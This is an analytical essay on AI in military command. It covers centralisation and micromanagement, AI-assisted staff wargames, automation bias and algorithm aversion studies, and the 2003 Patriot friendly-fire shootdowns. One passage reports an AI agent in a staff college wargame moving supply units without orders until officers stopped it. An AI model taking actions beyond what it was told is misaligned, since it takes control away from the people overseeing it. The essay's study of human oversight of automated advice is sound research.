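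In *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, Miller makes a military case for central control. Senior commanders see how each fight fits into the whole, have staffs to help them, and usually don't have to think about their own survival while deciding. Miller argues that mission command remains suitable in many circumstances but shouldn't be the only approach. Decentralised units adapt better to surprises and centralised ones coordinate better, so the right balance depends on whether the battle needs more adaptability or more coordination.

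Miller's example comes from analyst Jack Watling's description of attacks in Ukraine. Drones survey a sector, then drones and artillery isolate it. Next, a mix of weapons, including ground robots, wears down the defenders and pins them in place. Only then can tanks and infantry close in. A company commander who saw a gap and attacked early, as mission command might encourage him to do, would probably lose his company.

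This is a strong argument for letting a senior headquarters decide when the company attacks. It does little to justify the one-star general who positioned individual soldiers, because he wasn't coordinating them with anything the captain couldn't see. Headquarters usually knows more than the people on the ground about the timing between units, but less about what is happening within one.

### Live video in Ukraine

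Drones now give brigade commanders in Ukraine a live view of fights that only a battalion, company or platoon commander would once have seen. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military, warns that this tempts them to intervene and gives them an illusion of control. He points out that an icon can show where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in the past 48 hours or whether its soldiers trust their new replacements.

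McDermott draws a parallel with Aleksandr Svechin, a Russian officer who commanded a regiment in 1915 and whose account of it McDermott has translated. Higher headquarters ordered Svechin to stay forward and protect a neighbouring corps. The order reached him hours after he had begun to withdraw, and division headquarters then rebuked him in writing for disobeying it. When Svechin confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of his actions. Headquarters had written the rebuke mainly to protect itself in its dealings with another formation.

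A live feed might have prevented the late order, because headquarters would have seen the regiment moving. But headquarters would still have had a motive for the rebuke, and a recording would have given it more to criticize. McDermott also argues that an army can find and strike targets faster while its decision-making stays rigid, and that Russia's progress with drones hasn't by itself fixed its weaknesses in leadership and initiative.

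He gives no example of a Ukrainian or Russian commander taking over a subordinate's fight by video, and he cites no interviews or surveys. His warning fits what officers said about Iraq, where some headquarters learned to watch without interfering. But those headquarters had years to learn, and their enemy could not jam the network or shoot down many of the drones.

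## Does AI relieve or intensify micromanagement?

Drone video gave generals far more to watch without giving them more time to watch it. AI could ease this shortage of time, because software can scan every feed and report and pick out what seems important. Some writers expect this to reduce micromanagement, since a general with good summaries has less reason to supervise a company closely. Others expect it to increase micromanagement, since the summaries would make it possible to closely supervise every company at once. Both arguments are reasonable, and there is very little evidence for either.

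### The case for relief

One argument that AI relieves micromanagement is that it could shrink headquarters. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) says that staffs have grown to handle new kinds of information and now have too many people involved in the same work, which endangers mission command. It proposes giving routine staff work to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out a series of tasks towards a goal. A smaller staff would presumably also send fewer questions down to the units.

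In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) propose a system in which a lot of information goes up the chain of command and very little comes down, which they consider a strength. Software first turns raw data from the field, such as drone footage and reports, into structured records of people, places, events and the links between them. It then condenses those records into short guidance for whoever needs it. Matei and Reed cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, according to which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

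Their example is a Ukrainian intelligence captain near Bakhmut. Analysts at headquarters study the whole battlefield, while he sees a clean map with enemy markers. He gets one alert, about a suspected armoured column three kilometres to the north, and requests a strike without leaving his position.

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose captain has analysis that once required a large staff. The captain has drone and satellite data and predictive models of the terrain. Algorithms suggest where to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the suggestions. Armies have often kept decisions at a higher level because only that level had the analysts. Giving a company the same analysis would remove that reason.

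Speed may also force generals to delegate. Hofstetter, Geller and Gerster write in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* that it did so in nineteenth-century Prussia. If AI makes small units faster again, a general who insists on approving each move will slow his own army. Software on a unit's own devices would also keep working when jamming or a cyberattack cut the unit off.

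The argument about analysis is the most convincing of these, but Hofstetter and colleagues expect junior leaders under time pressure to follow the software's recommendations without much scrutiny. If they do, the general has delegated to the software, and the lieutenant has gained little.

The argument from speed is weaker. The Prussian general could not reach a distant regiment in time, whereas a modern general can order his units to wait for his approval. Waiting is slow, but armies already accept the delay for strikes that may kill many civilians.

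Good summaries may not reduce micromanagement either, because a general with no excuse for interfering may still be tempted to. Matei and Reed concede that better visibility can tempt leaders "to hover over every tactical decision". They trust careful design to prevent this, but they report no trial of their proposed framework.

### The case for intensification

The opposing argument is that limited attention has restricted how much generals can micromanage. A general with 20 video feeds can watch only one properly, so he leaves the other 19 companies alone. If software condenses all 20 feeds, he can follow every company closely enough to interfere.

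Retired French lieutenant general Desclaux and co-author Prebot write in *Command and Control at the Autonomy and Cognitive Era* that AI could let a distant strategic headquarters use tactical weapons directly, furthering the centralisation that came with networks and drones.

AI software that has both the plan and the units' positions can also alert headquarters whenever a company is late or off its route. When a headquarters in Iraq noticed within a minute that soldiers had left their checkpoint, somebody had to be looking at the map. With automatic alerts, nobody would have to watch it.

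Mission command often requires subordinates to deviate from the plan. A lieutenant who finds the bridge mined and crosses at a ford has left the plan to achieve its aim, but on a screen he looks much like a lieutenant who is lost. Hofstetter and colleagues want higher command to keep a continuous flow of information and intervene only when necessary, but a headquarters that gets an alert for every such deviation will often decide it needs to intervene.

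Finally, AI makes detailed orders easier to produce, and there is some evidence for this. In *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Thad Weist, an instructor at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students acted as a division's staff. One medical service officer, who was not an expert in targeting or intelligence collection, played the corps headquarters above them. The instructors therefore had a language model produce the corps's updates and guidance from doctrine, the corps's original order and the division's briefing slides.

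The intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with the model, up from rarely more than three in earlier years. The longer summaries included updated statements of the commander's intent and instructions for reallocating air support. When the instructors simulated a neighbouring division falling 12 hours behind, the model generated two new intelligence questions about a possible gap between the units.

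The exercise suggests that staff labour no longer limits how much detail a headquarters can send. In Iraq, by contrast, somebody had to write each of the 22 pages that one officer's superiors came to expect. The exercise was meant to give students plenty to react to, so it doesn't show that a real corps would send its divisions 20 pages. Weist himself warns that over-reliance on AI may lead to "voluminous but shallow products".

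Reading is no faster than before. At two minutes a page, a division needs 40 minutes to read 20 pages of corps guidance, compared with six minutes for the three pages it used to get. The division could have its own model summarise the guidance, which might bring it back to roughly three pages.

### An hour of a general's attention

A hypothetical example helps compare the two arguments. Suppose the units under one general need 120 decisions an hour. He takes 12 minutes to understand a case and three to decide it, so he can handle four an hour, or 3.3 per cent of the total. If AI cuts the 12 minutes to one, he can handle 15, or 12.5 per cent. Somebody else still has to make the other 105 decisions.

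He could also stick to his four cases, which would now take him 16 minutes and leave 44 for the wider campaign. Desclaux and Prebot hope for something similar, writing that better tools will free commanders to think about what comes next. The same software can relieve micromanagement or intensify it, depending on how the general uses the time.

Subordinates would notice if the general's share of decisions rose to 12.5 per cent. If a captain makes six of the 120 decisions and the general picks his cases at random, the chance that he takes at least one of hers in a given hour rises from about 19 per cent to about 56 per cent. A captain who expects to be overruled most hours may start asking for permission first, and then the general influences decisions that he never looks at.

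AI may also speed up the units. If they raise 480 decisions an hour instead of 120, the general's 15 cases are 3.1 per cent of the total, slightly less than his share before AI. At 450 decisions an hour, his share would be the same as before. It grows only if the number of cases he can handle grows faster than the number of decisions his units raise.

| Minutes to grasp a case | Minutes to decide it | Cases an hour | Share of 120 decisions | Share of 480 decisions |
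|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 16.7% | 4.2% |

Three minutes of judgement per case limits him to 20 cases an hour, just as the ten-minute review sets a limit in the targeting cycle. To decide all 120 in an hour himself, he could spend only 30 seconds on each.

In practice the general wouldn't pick decisions at random. Suppose that 12 of the 120 could have serious political consequences and the software identifies them reliably. He could then decide all 12 in 48 minutes, when before he could have decided only four in that time. This would be a good use of AI, because a senior commander can reasonably claim such decisions. If the software instead flags whatever departs from the plan, he will spend the same 48 minutes on matters such as where a lieutenant crosses a river.

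### Who gets the judgement

The general's hour also illustrates the economic argument in Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Prediction here means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a shape in a video is a tank. Judgement means deciding how much to value each possible outcome. Just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper, they need more judgement to use predictions when predictions become easier to make.

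Before AI, the general spent 12 minutes of his hour judging. With AI, he spends 45 minutes judging if he takes on 15 cases. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) expects staffs to shift similarly, spending less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier essay by the same pair, explains who is likely to make the judgements. If people can state in advance which action suits which conditions, one person can make the judgement once and machines can apply it to many cases, which gives an organisation a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. If the right action depends on details that nobody can list beforehand, someone has to judge each case, and decisions move down the hierarchy.

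Their example is medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a developer can build the choice into the software and individual doctors have little to add. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies widely between patients, so the software can offer a prediction but the doctor has to choose the treatment.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work in the same way. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so they are good candidates for automation. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines have to work together. Automation is dangerous where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and Goldfarb and Lindsay give targeting errors as the example. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where the data are poor and the judgements are difficult.

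They expect judgement to spread through the ranks because most military operations, in their view, involve poor data and difficult judgements. They think junior soldiers will have to assess whether a prediction rests on reliable data and whether acting on it serves the mission. This could reduce micromanagement, but they also expect politicians and senior officers to get more involved in tactical matters, because spreading judgement gives more people a veto over each decision. A captain could then have more to decide while more people second-guess her decisions.

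Johnson (2022) reasonably objects that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will blur. A "hostile" label is formally a prediction, but an officer who sees it, especially a tired one, may feel that most of the decision has already been made.

Hofstetter and colleagues think the right amount of centralisation varies with the level of command, the task and the type of AI. They favour central control for the opening of a large joint campaign, supported by large language models that combine intelligence from many sources, but would let a special operations team deep in enemy territory decide for itself, using software on its own devices. Commanders may also centralise control temporarily to synchronise a decisive attack.

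That is sensible, and it partly answers an older complaint. Hill and Niemi (2017) wrote in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that the doctrine is biased towards decentralisation from the start but gives officers no tools for deciding where control should lie. Hofstetter and colleagues name the factors to consider, but their model is conceptual, and a commander couldn't use it to decide how much control to keep on a given day. They also acknowledge that headquarters tend to recentralise with each new technology, and that the French Army has found some of its digital tools can discourage initiative. Headquarters may find it harder to return control after the decisive attack than to take it.

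### Control by settings

A general can control individual cases without looking at them. He can set the minimum confidence score for a target, the categories of target that units may attack and the civilian harm he will permit, and the software can apply those limits to all 120 decisions an hour. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe this possibility in general terms: "The commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute." In Gaza, for example, the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept reportedly shaped the use of Lavender.

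A general can affect many more cases by changing a setting than by reviewing cases personally. Suppose that 60 of the 120 candidates each hour go on for approval at a threshold of 80 per cent, and 30 at 90 per cent. Raising the threshold once from 80 to 90 per cent removes 30 candidates an hour, or 720 a day. If the general decided 15 cases an hour around the clock, he would get through only 360 a day.

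The confidence threshold for a strike implies a judgement about how bad mistakes are. Suppose a correct strike does one unit of good and a wrong strike does nine units of harm. If *p* is the probability that the software has identified the target correctly, a strike does more good than harm on average only when *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), which means above 90 per cent. If a wrong strike does only four units of harm, the threshold drops to 80 per cent. A general who lowers the threshold from 90 to 80 per cent is therefore treating a mistake as less than half as bad as before, whether or not he realises it.

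This is simple decision theory and does not test whether a strike is lawful. It also assumes that a score of 90 means the software is right nine times in ten, which may be false in unfamiliar terrain. If the general leaves the setting at the manufacturer's default, an engineer has made the judgement for him.

Other settings, such as how software ranks options, are less visible. In an American Air Force exercise called DASH 2, two companies' software produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, according to RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025). That is about 300 per problem, far more than anyone would read during a battle. The software ranked them by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, so whoever translated that intent into a ranking strongly influenced which few solutions the staff would consider.

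Desclaux and Prebot propose such an arrangement as a design principle. People would stay in full control of the slower process that turns strategy into tasks. The faster process, which deals with fleeting targets, would become more autonomous, provided it was "totally enslaved" to the slower one.

Senior commanders have always issued rules of engagement, and a corps-wide limit on civilian harm is one such rule. But a headquarters can also set a limit for one company in one village for the next hour, which amounts to micromanagement even if nobody speaks to the company commander.

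Many settings will fall somewhere between these examples. A setting may take effect before a captain sees the case, whereas she can read a written rule, ask what it means and notice when it doesn't fit.

She can also override the setting more easily when it is too loose than when it is too strict. If too many targets get through, she can reject them one by one, as long as she has time. But a strict setting may keep a vehicle that scores 79 off her screen, and she won't know there is anything to dispute. To override it then, she would have to be able to see the setting, call up what it has hidden and act on it without asking headquarters. In the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, operators could at least switch off an algorithm when the weather made it unreliable.

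There is a practical reason to allow such departures. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the problem the software has learned to solve. For example, if units never attack anything that looks like a farm vehicle, the enemy will start moving ammunition in farm vehicles. The company on the spot will probably notice the change before headquarters does.

Settings can also support mission command if junior leaders control them. Jensen and Kwon imagine a soldier giving a swarm of drones an objective, the reason for it, and a set of limits and preferences, much as a commander would brief a subordinate. The soldier uses the same technique as the general, but the settings are now chosen by the person closest to the fight.

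### What staff exercises have found

Staff exercises provide some evidence that AI speeds up planning, and Weist's exercise provides some evidence that it makes detailed guidance easy to produce. The other claims rest on argument: that filtering information will calm generals, that AI analysis will give junior leaders more freedom, that speed will make central control unworkable, that alerts will prompt commanders to interfere, and that system settings will replace orders.

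The largest reported gain in planning comes from a wargame on 12 November 2025, described in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal). Thirty-two officer-students in two groups played the staff of a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific. Each turn, they entered their units' tasks, purposes and locations in a spreadsheet. An AI agent used doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities to work out the results, which the officers checked and corrected before moving on.

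Officers using an AI agent completed nine turns of a wargame in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two. In the sixth turn, the agent spotted a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students responsible for supplies had missed. The officers also had to correct the agent. They made the enemy's missiles deadlier when the agent underestimated them, and they stopped it from moving supply units without orders.

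The gain may be smaller than it looks. The article says that both groups with AI completed nine turns "in total", which could mean four or five each, only about twice as many as the best groups without AI. Instructors and students at the college wrote the article, and they don't say how the college chose which students would have AI. They report that the students with AI identified 40 per cent more risks and alternative developments, but they give no counts.

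The speed of the checking is also a little worrying. The agent's reports ran to 800 to 1,200 words, which takes three to five minutes to read at 240 words a minute, but the officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate each one. Unless they had read each report beforehand or divided it among themselves, they were skimming.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two less encouraging exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team planning for the Pacific had access to Donovan, a system from the American company Scale AI. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it, and once they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for solutions. Donovan's plan looked plausible but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this about 30 minutes into the game, yet one still said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game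 because of the delay.

In the other exercise, students wrote American policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither their responses nor the software's output mentioned Taiwan, and an instructor pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about a possibility that nothing in their input suggests. One class is weak evidence for such a general claim, and they describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential".

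The Pacific game suggests that detailed orders could be dangerous when they take little effort to produce. The players struggled to abandon a flawed plan even though they had requested it themselves and were free to discard it. They would presumably have found it even harder to abandon if it had come from a general's headquarters.

None of these exercises could have detected micromanagement. The wargames had a single level of staff, with no live subordinates to interfere with. Weist's exercise had two levels, but its corps consisted of a language model and a medical officer, so there was no general whose behaviour might have changed. Desclaux and Prebot planned to test the relief argument more closely with a tool that would track only the information a commander had named as critical to his main decisions. They hoped to try it in a NATO exercise at the end of 2019, but their paper reports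 no results.

Literature reviews can't fill the gap. In *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026) coded 388 sources and concluded that AI shifts people from deliberating to validating machine-generated options. They counted how often themes appeared in the texts, so their results don't show whether the person validating the options is a captain or a general.

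Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* urges the Pentagon to compare staffs with and without AI agents in every major wargame that uses AI. Scale AI sells such agents and presumably expects them to do well, but the proposal is good, and it suggests that these comparisons are not yet routine. To reveal anything about micromanagement, the wargame would also need companies of real troops, a general above them who is free to interfere, and an observer to record how often the general does so.

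## Why do people over-trust or reject machine advice?

In the War College's Pacific game, players stuck with a flawed plan because a machine had written it. Psychologists have produced the same kind of mistake in flight simulators since the 1990s. They have also found the opposite mistake, in which people refuse to use a program even after seeing it forecast better than they do. Most of this evidence comes from students, pilots and doctors. It helps explain how American air defences shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two friendly jets in 2003, though neither case fits the theory exactly.

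### Acting on a false alarm, missing a real one

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes errors of commission by pilots on simulated flights. Before take-off, researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning display. When the display falsely announced a fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

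Pilots' memories can also hide such errors. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An inquiry that relies on operators' recollections could therefore conclude that they had checked.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, as an example of an error of omission. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

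In targeting, an analyst makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a tractor because the software labelled it a tank, and an error of omission by overlooking an ambulance beside a real tank because the software drew no box around it. The error of omission is harder to find later, since a log of approved and rejected recommendations won't include the ambulance.

### The founding experiment

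*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response, and the rest had only the map and gauges. The researchers warned the first group that the aid could fail and told everyone that the gauges were always right.

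The eight flights, each about eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid gave correct prompts for 88, no prompt for six and wrong instructions for six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, whereas students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

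| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where the aid failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed.

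This total counts every error equally. If errors on the 12 failed events counted double, the students would have done slightly worse with the aid. A wrongly approved strike can easily be more than twice as bad as a missed target, so a better average score isn't enough to show that a targeting aid is worth having.

The students relied too much on the aid even though they underrated it. They guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Officers who say they are sceptical of their software may also rely on it too much.

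Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was fairly strong, at 0.66, but it comes from only 39 students. They answered questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have relied on the aid first and decided later that it had been responsible.

### Why people stop checking

Skitka and her colleagues suggest several reasons for automation bias. Checking takes effort, and people avoid effort when an answer is already on the screen. People also tend to work less hard when they share a task, and they may treat the computer as a colleague who is covering part of it. Many also regard a computer as an authority that knows more than they do.

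The experiment gives some support to the idea of sharing a task. Students with the aid checked less, but they followed the moving target no better than students without it and found the work just as hard. If the aid had simply freed their attention, they should have followed the target better.

Skitka reports another experiment in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the students who flew alone. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. It had no effect on omissions, perhaps because the warning led students to check the advice they saw, and in an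 omission the screen shows no advice to check.

Responsibility seems to matter only when people feel it. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots more accountable and found no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a commander can produce the feeling. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a similar failure in hiring, where reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't reduce their bias.

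### Experience, workload and the cost of a check

A 2023 study described by BrainFacts shows both the value and the risks of machine advice in medicine. When 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans, AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. In every 100 diagnoses, the clinicians made about nine fewer mistakes with AI, and bias accounted for just under two of those that remained. Hospitals would have good reason to keep using the AI while trying to catch the mistakes caused by bias.

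Experience gives people only limited protection against over-trusting machine advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions. Among pilots, however, Mosier and colleagues found that the experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. A possible explanation is that experts are better at recognising bad advice, but years of working with reliable equipment have taught them to expect an alert when something is wrong.

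The kind of experience may matter too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of child-welfare screeners who used a risk score, says that people who have learned to decide without a score can more easily override a wrong one. Many older intelligence analysts learned to read drone footage before software labelled it, but their successors may never have to.

Kahn and colleagues say that time limits, workload and task difficulty can either increase or reduce automation bias. A busy person has less time to check the machine's advice, but someone doing an easy task may also stop paying attention. In Skitka's experiment, students who found the task easier tended to follow more wrong instructions.

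The amount of work a check takes also matters. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they could check each one by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate. Checking a language model's output takes much longer. An officer who wants to verify one sentence in a 20-page intelligence summary may have to find the original report, read it and decide whether the model left anything out. That effort may explain why officers in the staff college wargame seem to have skimmed their AI agent's reports, and why the War College players were slow to notice the flaw in their plan. But neither exercise tested this, and haste could explain both.

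### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

As a system improves, people have less reason to check it. Suppose each check takes ten minutes. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the reviewer finds a mistake for every 100 minutes of work. If one in 100 is wrong, finding a mistake takes almost 17 hours, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, it takes about 167 hours, or roughly a month of eight-hour shifts. Even a conscientious reviewer with other work waiting would probably begin to skim.

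Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of mistakes in a poor system but only 20 per cent in a good one. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the poor system produces 100 mistakes, of which 20 get past the reviewer. The good system produces ten, of which eight get past. The good system is still safer, but the reviewer catches two mistakes instead of 80. A commander who assumes that the reviewer still catches 80 per cent will expect two mistakes to get through instead of eight.

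These catch rates are invented, and Skitka's experiment can't provide real ones because it tested an aid with only one level of reliability. But people who work with dependable automation describe the problem. Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot shortly before the 2016 crash. He became so comfortable that he "ended up blowing by exits" while absorbed in calls and emails. Kahn and colleagues also raise the concern that automation, while making flying safer, has left pilots less practised at taking over on the rare occasions when they must.

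Long periods of successful operation make Patriot air defence crews complacent, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system. Major General Michael Vane, who asked him to investigate the 2003 shootdowns, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert for that long.

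The mistakes that remain after engineers improve a program may be the hardest to recognise. Engineers can more easily fix a program that labels haystacks as tanks than one that mistakes decoys for tanks, because people can see the first error but may make the second themselves.

### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust machines too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted human health and behaviour about 10 per cent better than people on average. People still often prefer human forecasts, and the paper reports five studies of when they do.

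In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They used real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details to predict how each would rank among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Before making their choice, one group saw the results of their own forecasts for 15 applicants, another saw the model's results, a third saw both and the fourth saw neither.

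Each participant then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or for the model's, at one dollar for every forecast within five percentile points of the truth. The model was wrong by 22 points on average and the participants by about 27, so choosing the model would have earned them more, $1.78 instead of $1.38. But participants who had seen the model's results, including those who had watched it beat them, were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

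People lost much more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than they lost in themselves after seeing their own. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. When people trusted themselves and the model equally, most chose their own forecasts.

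Two of the other studies asked people to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model's results still made them less willing to use it. When the researchers counted only the people who had seen the model do better, the effect was too weak to rule out chance in the smaller study but clear in the repeat, which had 1,036 participants.

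Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who shrugs off their own choice of a slow route but loses faith in a satnav that makes the same mistake. They also found that people were more willing to bet on a forecasting model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own. Professionals whose judgement the software might replace could therefore be especially hard to persuade, although this finding comes from comparing two separate experiments.

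The participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten forecasts and couldn't correct individual ones. That choice is more like a commander's decision about whether to adopt a system than an analyst's judgment of a single target. Businesses also have to decide whether to adopt algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which didn't use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors.

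### When each tendency prevails

The studies of over-trust and of rejection put people in different situations, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Skitka's students had to respond within seconds while steering, and had to notice the aid's mistakes themselves. Dietvorst's participants had time to think and saw the correct answer after each practice forecast, so the model's errors were hard to miss.

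Automation bias therefore seems more likely when errors are hard to see, checking is tiresome and the person has other work to do. Algorithm aversion seems more likely when people have seen the system fail and have an alternative they trust, usually their own judgement. This is an inference, because neither experiment varied all these conditions. However, Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. People may trust a system too much at first, then too little after they see it fail.

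Military users may over-trust software when they don't see its mistakes, and ignore it when they see many. An analyst who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside, and so has little reason to distrust the software that proposed the strike. An operator whose software marks rocks as possible targets all day may start ignoring its alerts, including a correct one that marks a launcher.

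### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the jet began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

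The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification system, which should have replied automatically that the aircraft was friendly. It didn't reply, most likely because it had lost power without warning the pilots. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted identification codes, but the battery hadn't loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through another battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

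The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigators found no negligence.

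This was an error of commission, but the crew had much less evidence than Skitka's students, who could see gauges that contradicted the aid. The software had already used the lack of an identification reply to classify the aircraft, so when the crew took the missing reply as confirmation of the label, they were in effect counting the same evidence twice.

It is unclear whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The British summary describes the crew deciding to launch, and it calls the battery "autonomous" only in the sense of being cut off from headquarters. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the launch. But Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders put the launchers on standby so that the system could "remain" in automatic mode. If the battery was already in automatic mode,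 the crew had their minute to stop the launch rather than to approve it.

The standby arrangement contributed to the second shootdown. On 2 April, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Electromagnetic interference made a Patriot system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Hawley, an officer at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted to prepare to fire, but the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire at once. The interceptor searched for the non-existent missile, found White's jet instead, and killed him instantly.

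An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley disagrees and thinks the board judged him with hindsight. Over-trust explains only part of this case. The officer had tried to keep control over the launch, but he either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

### How the Army prepared its crews to trust Patriot

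The crews' trust in Patriot had a history going back to 1991, when its apparent success against Iraqi missiles made the Army confident in it. Hawley (2007) says in an earlier report on the shootdowns, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, that a series of tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but that the crews' training never covered these faults. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them with routine drills. Its own board of inquiry said the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

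Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in Iraq, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It judged that the Patriot air-defense system had performed very well against the missiles, but that a largely automatic system was poorly suited to skies where almost all the traffic was friendly.

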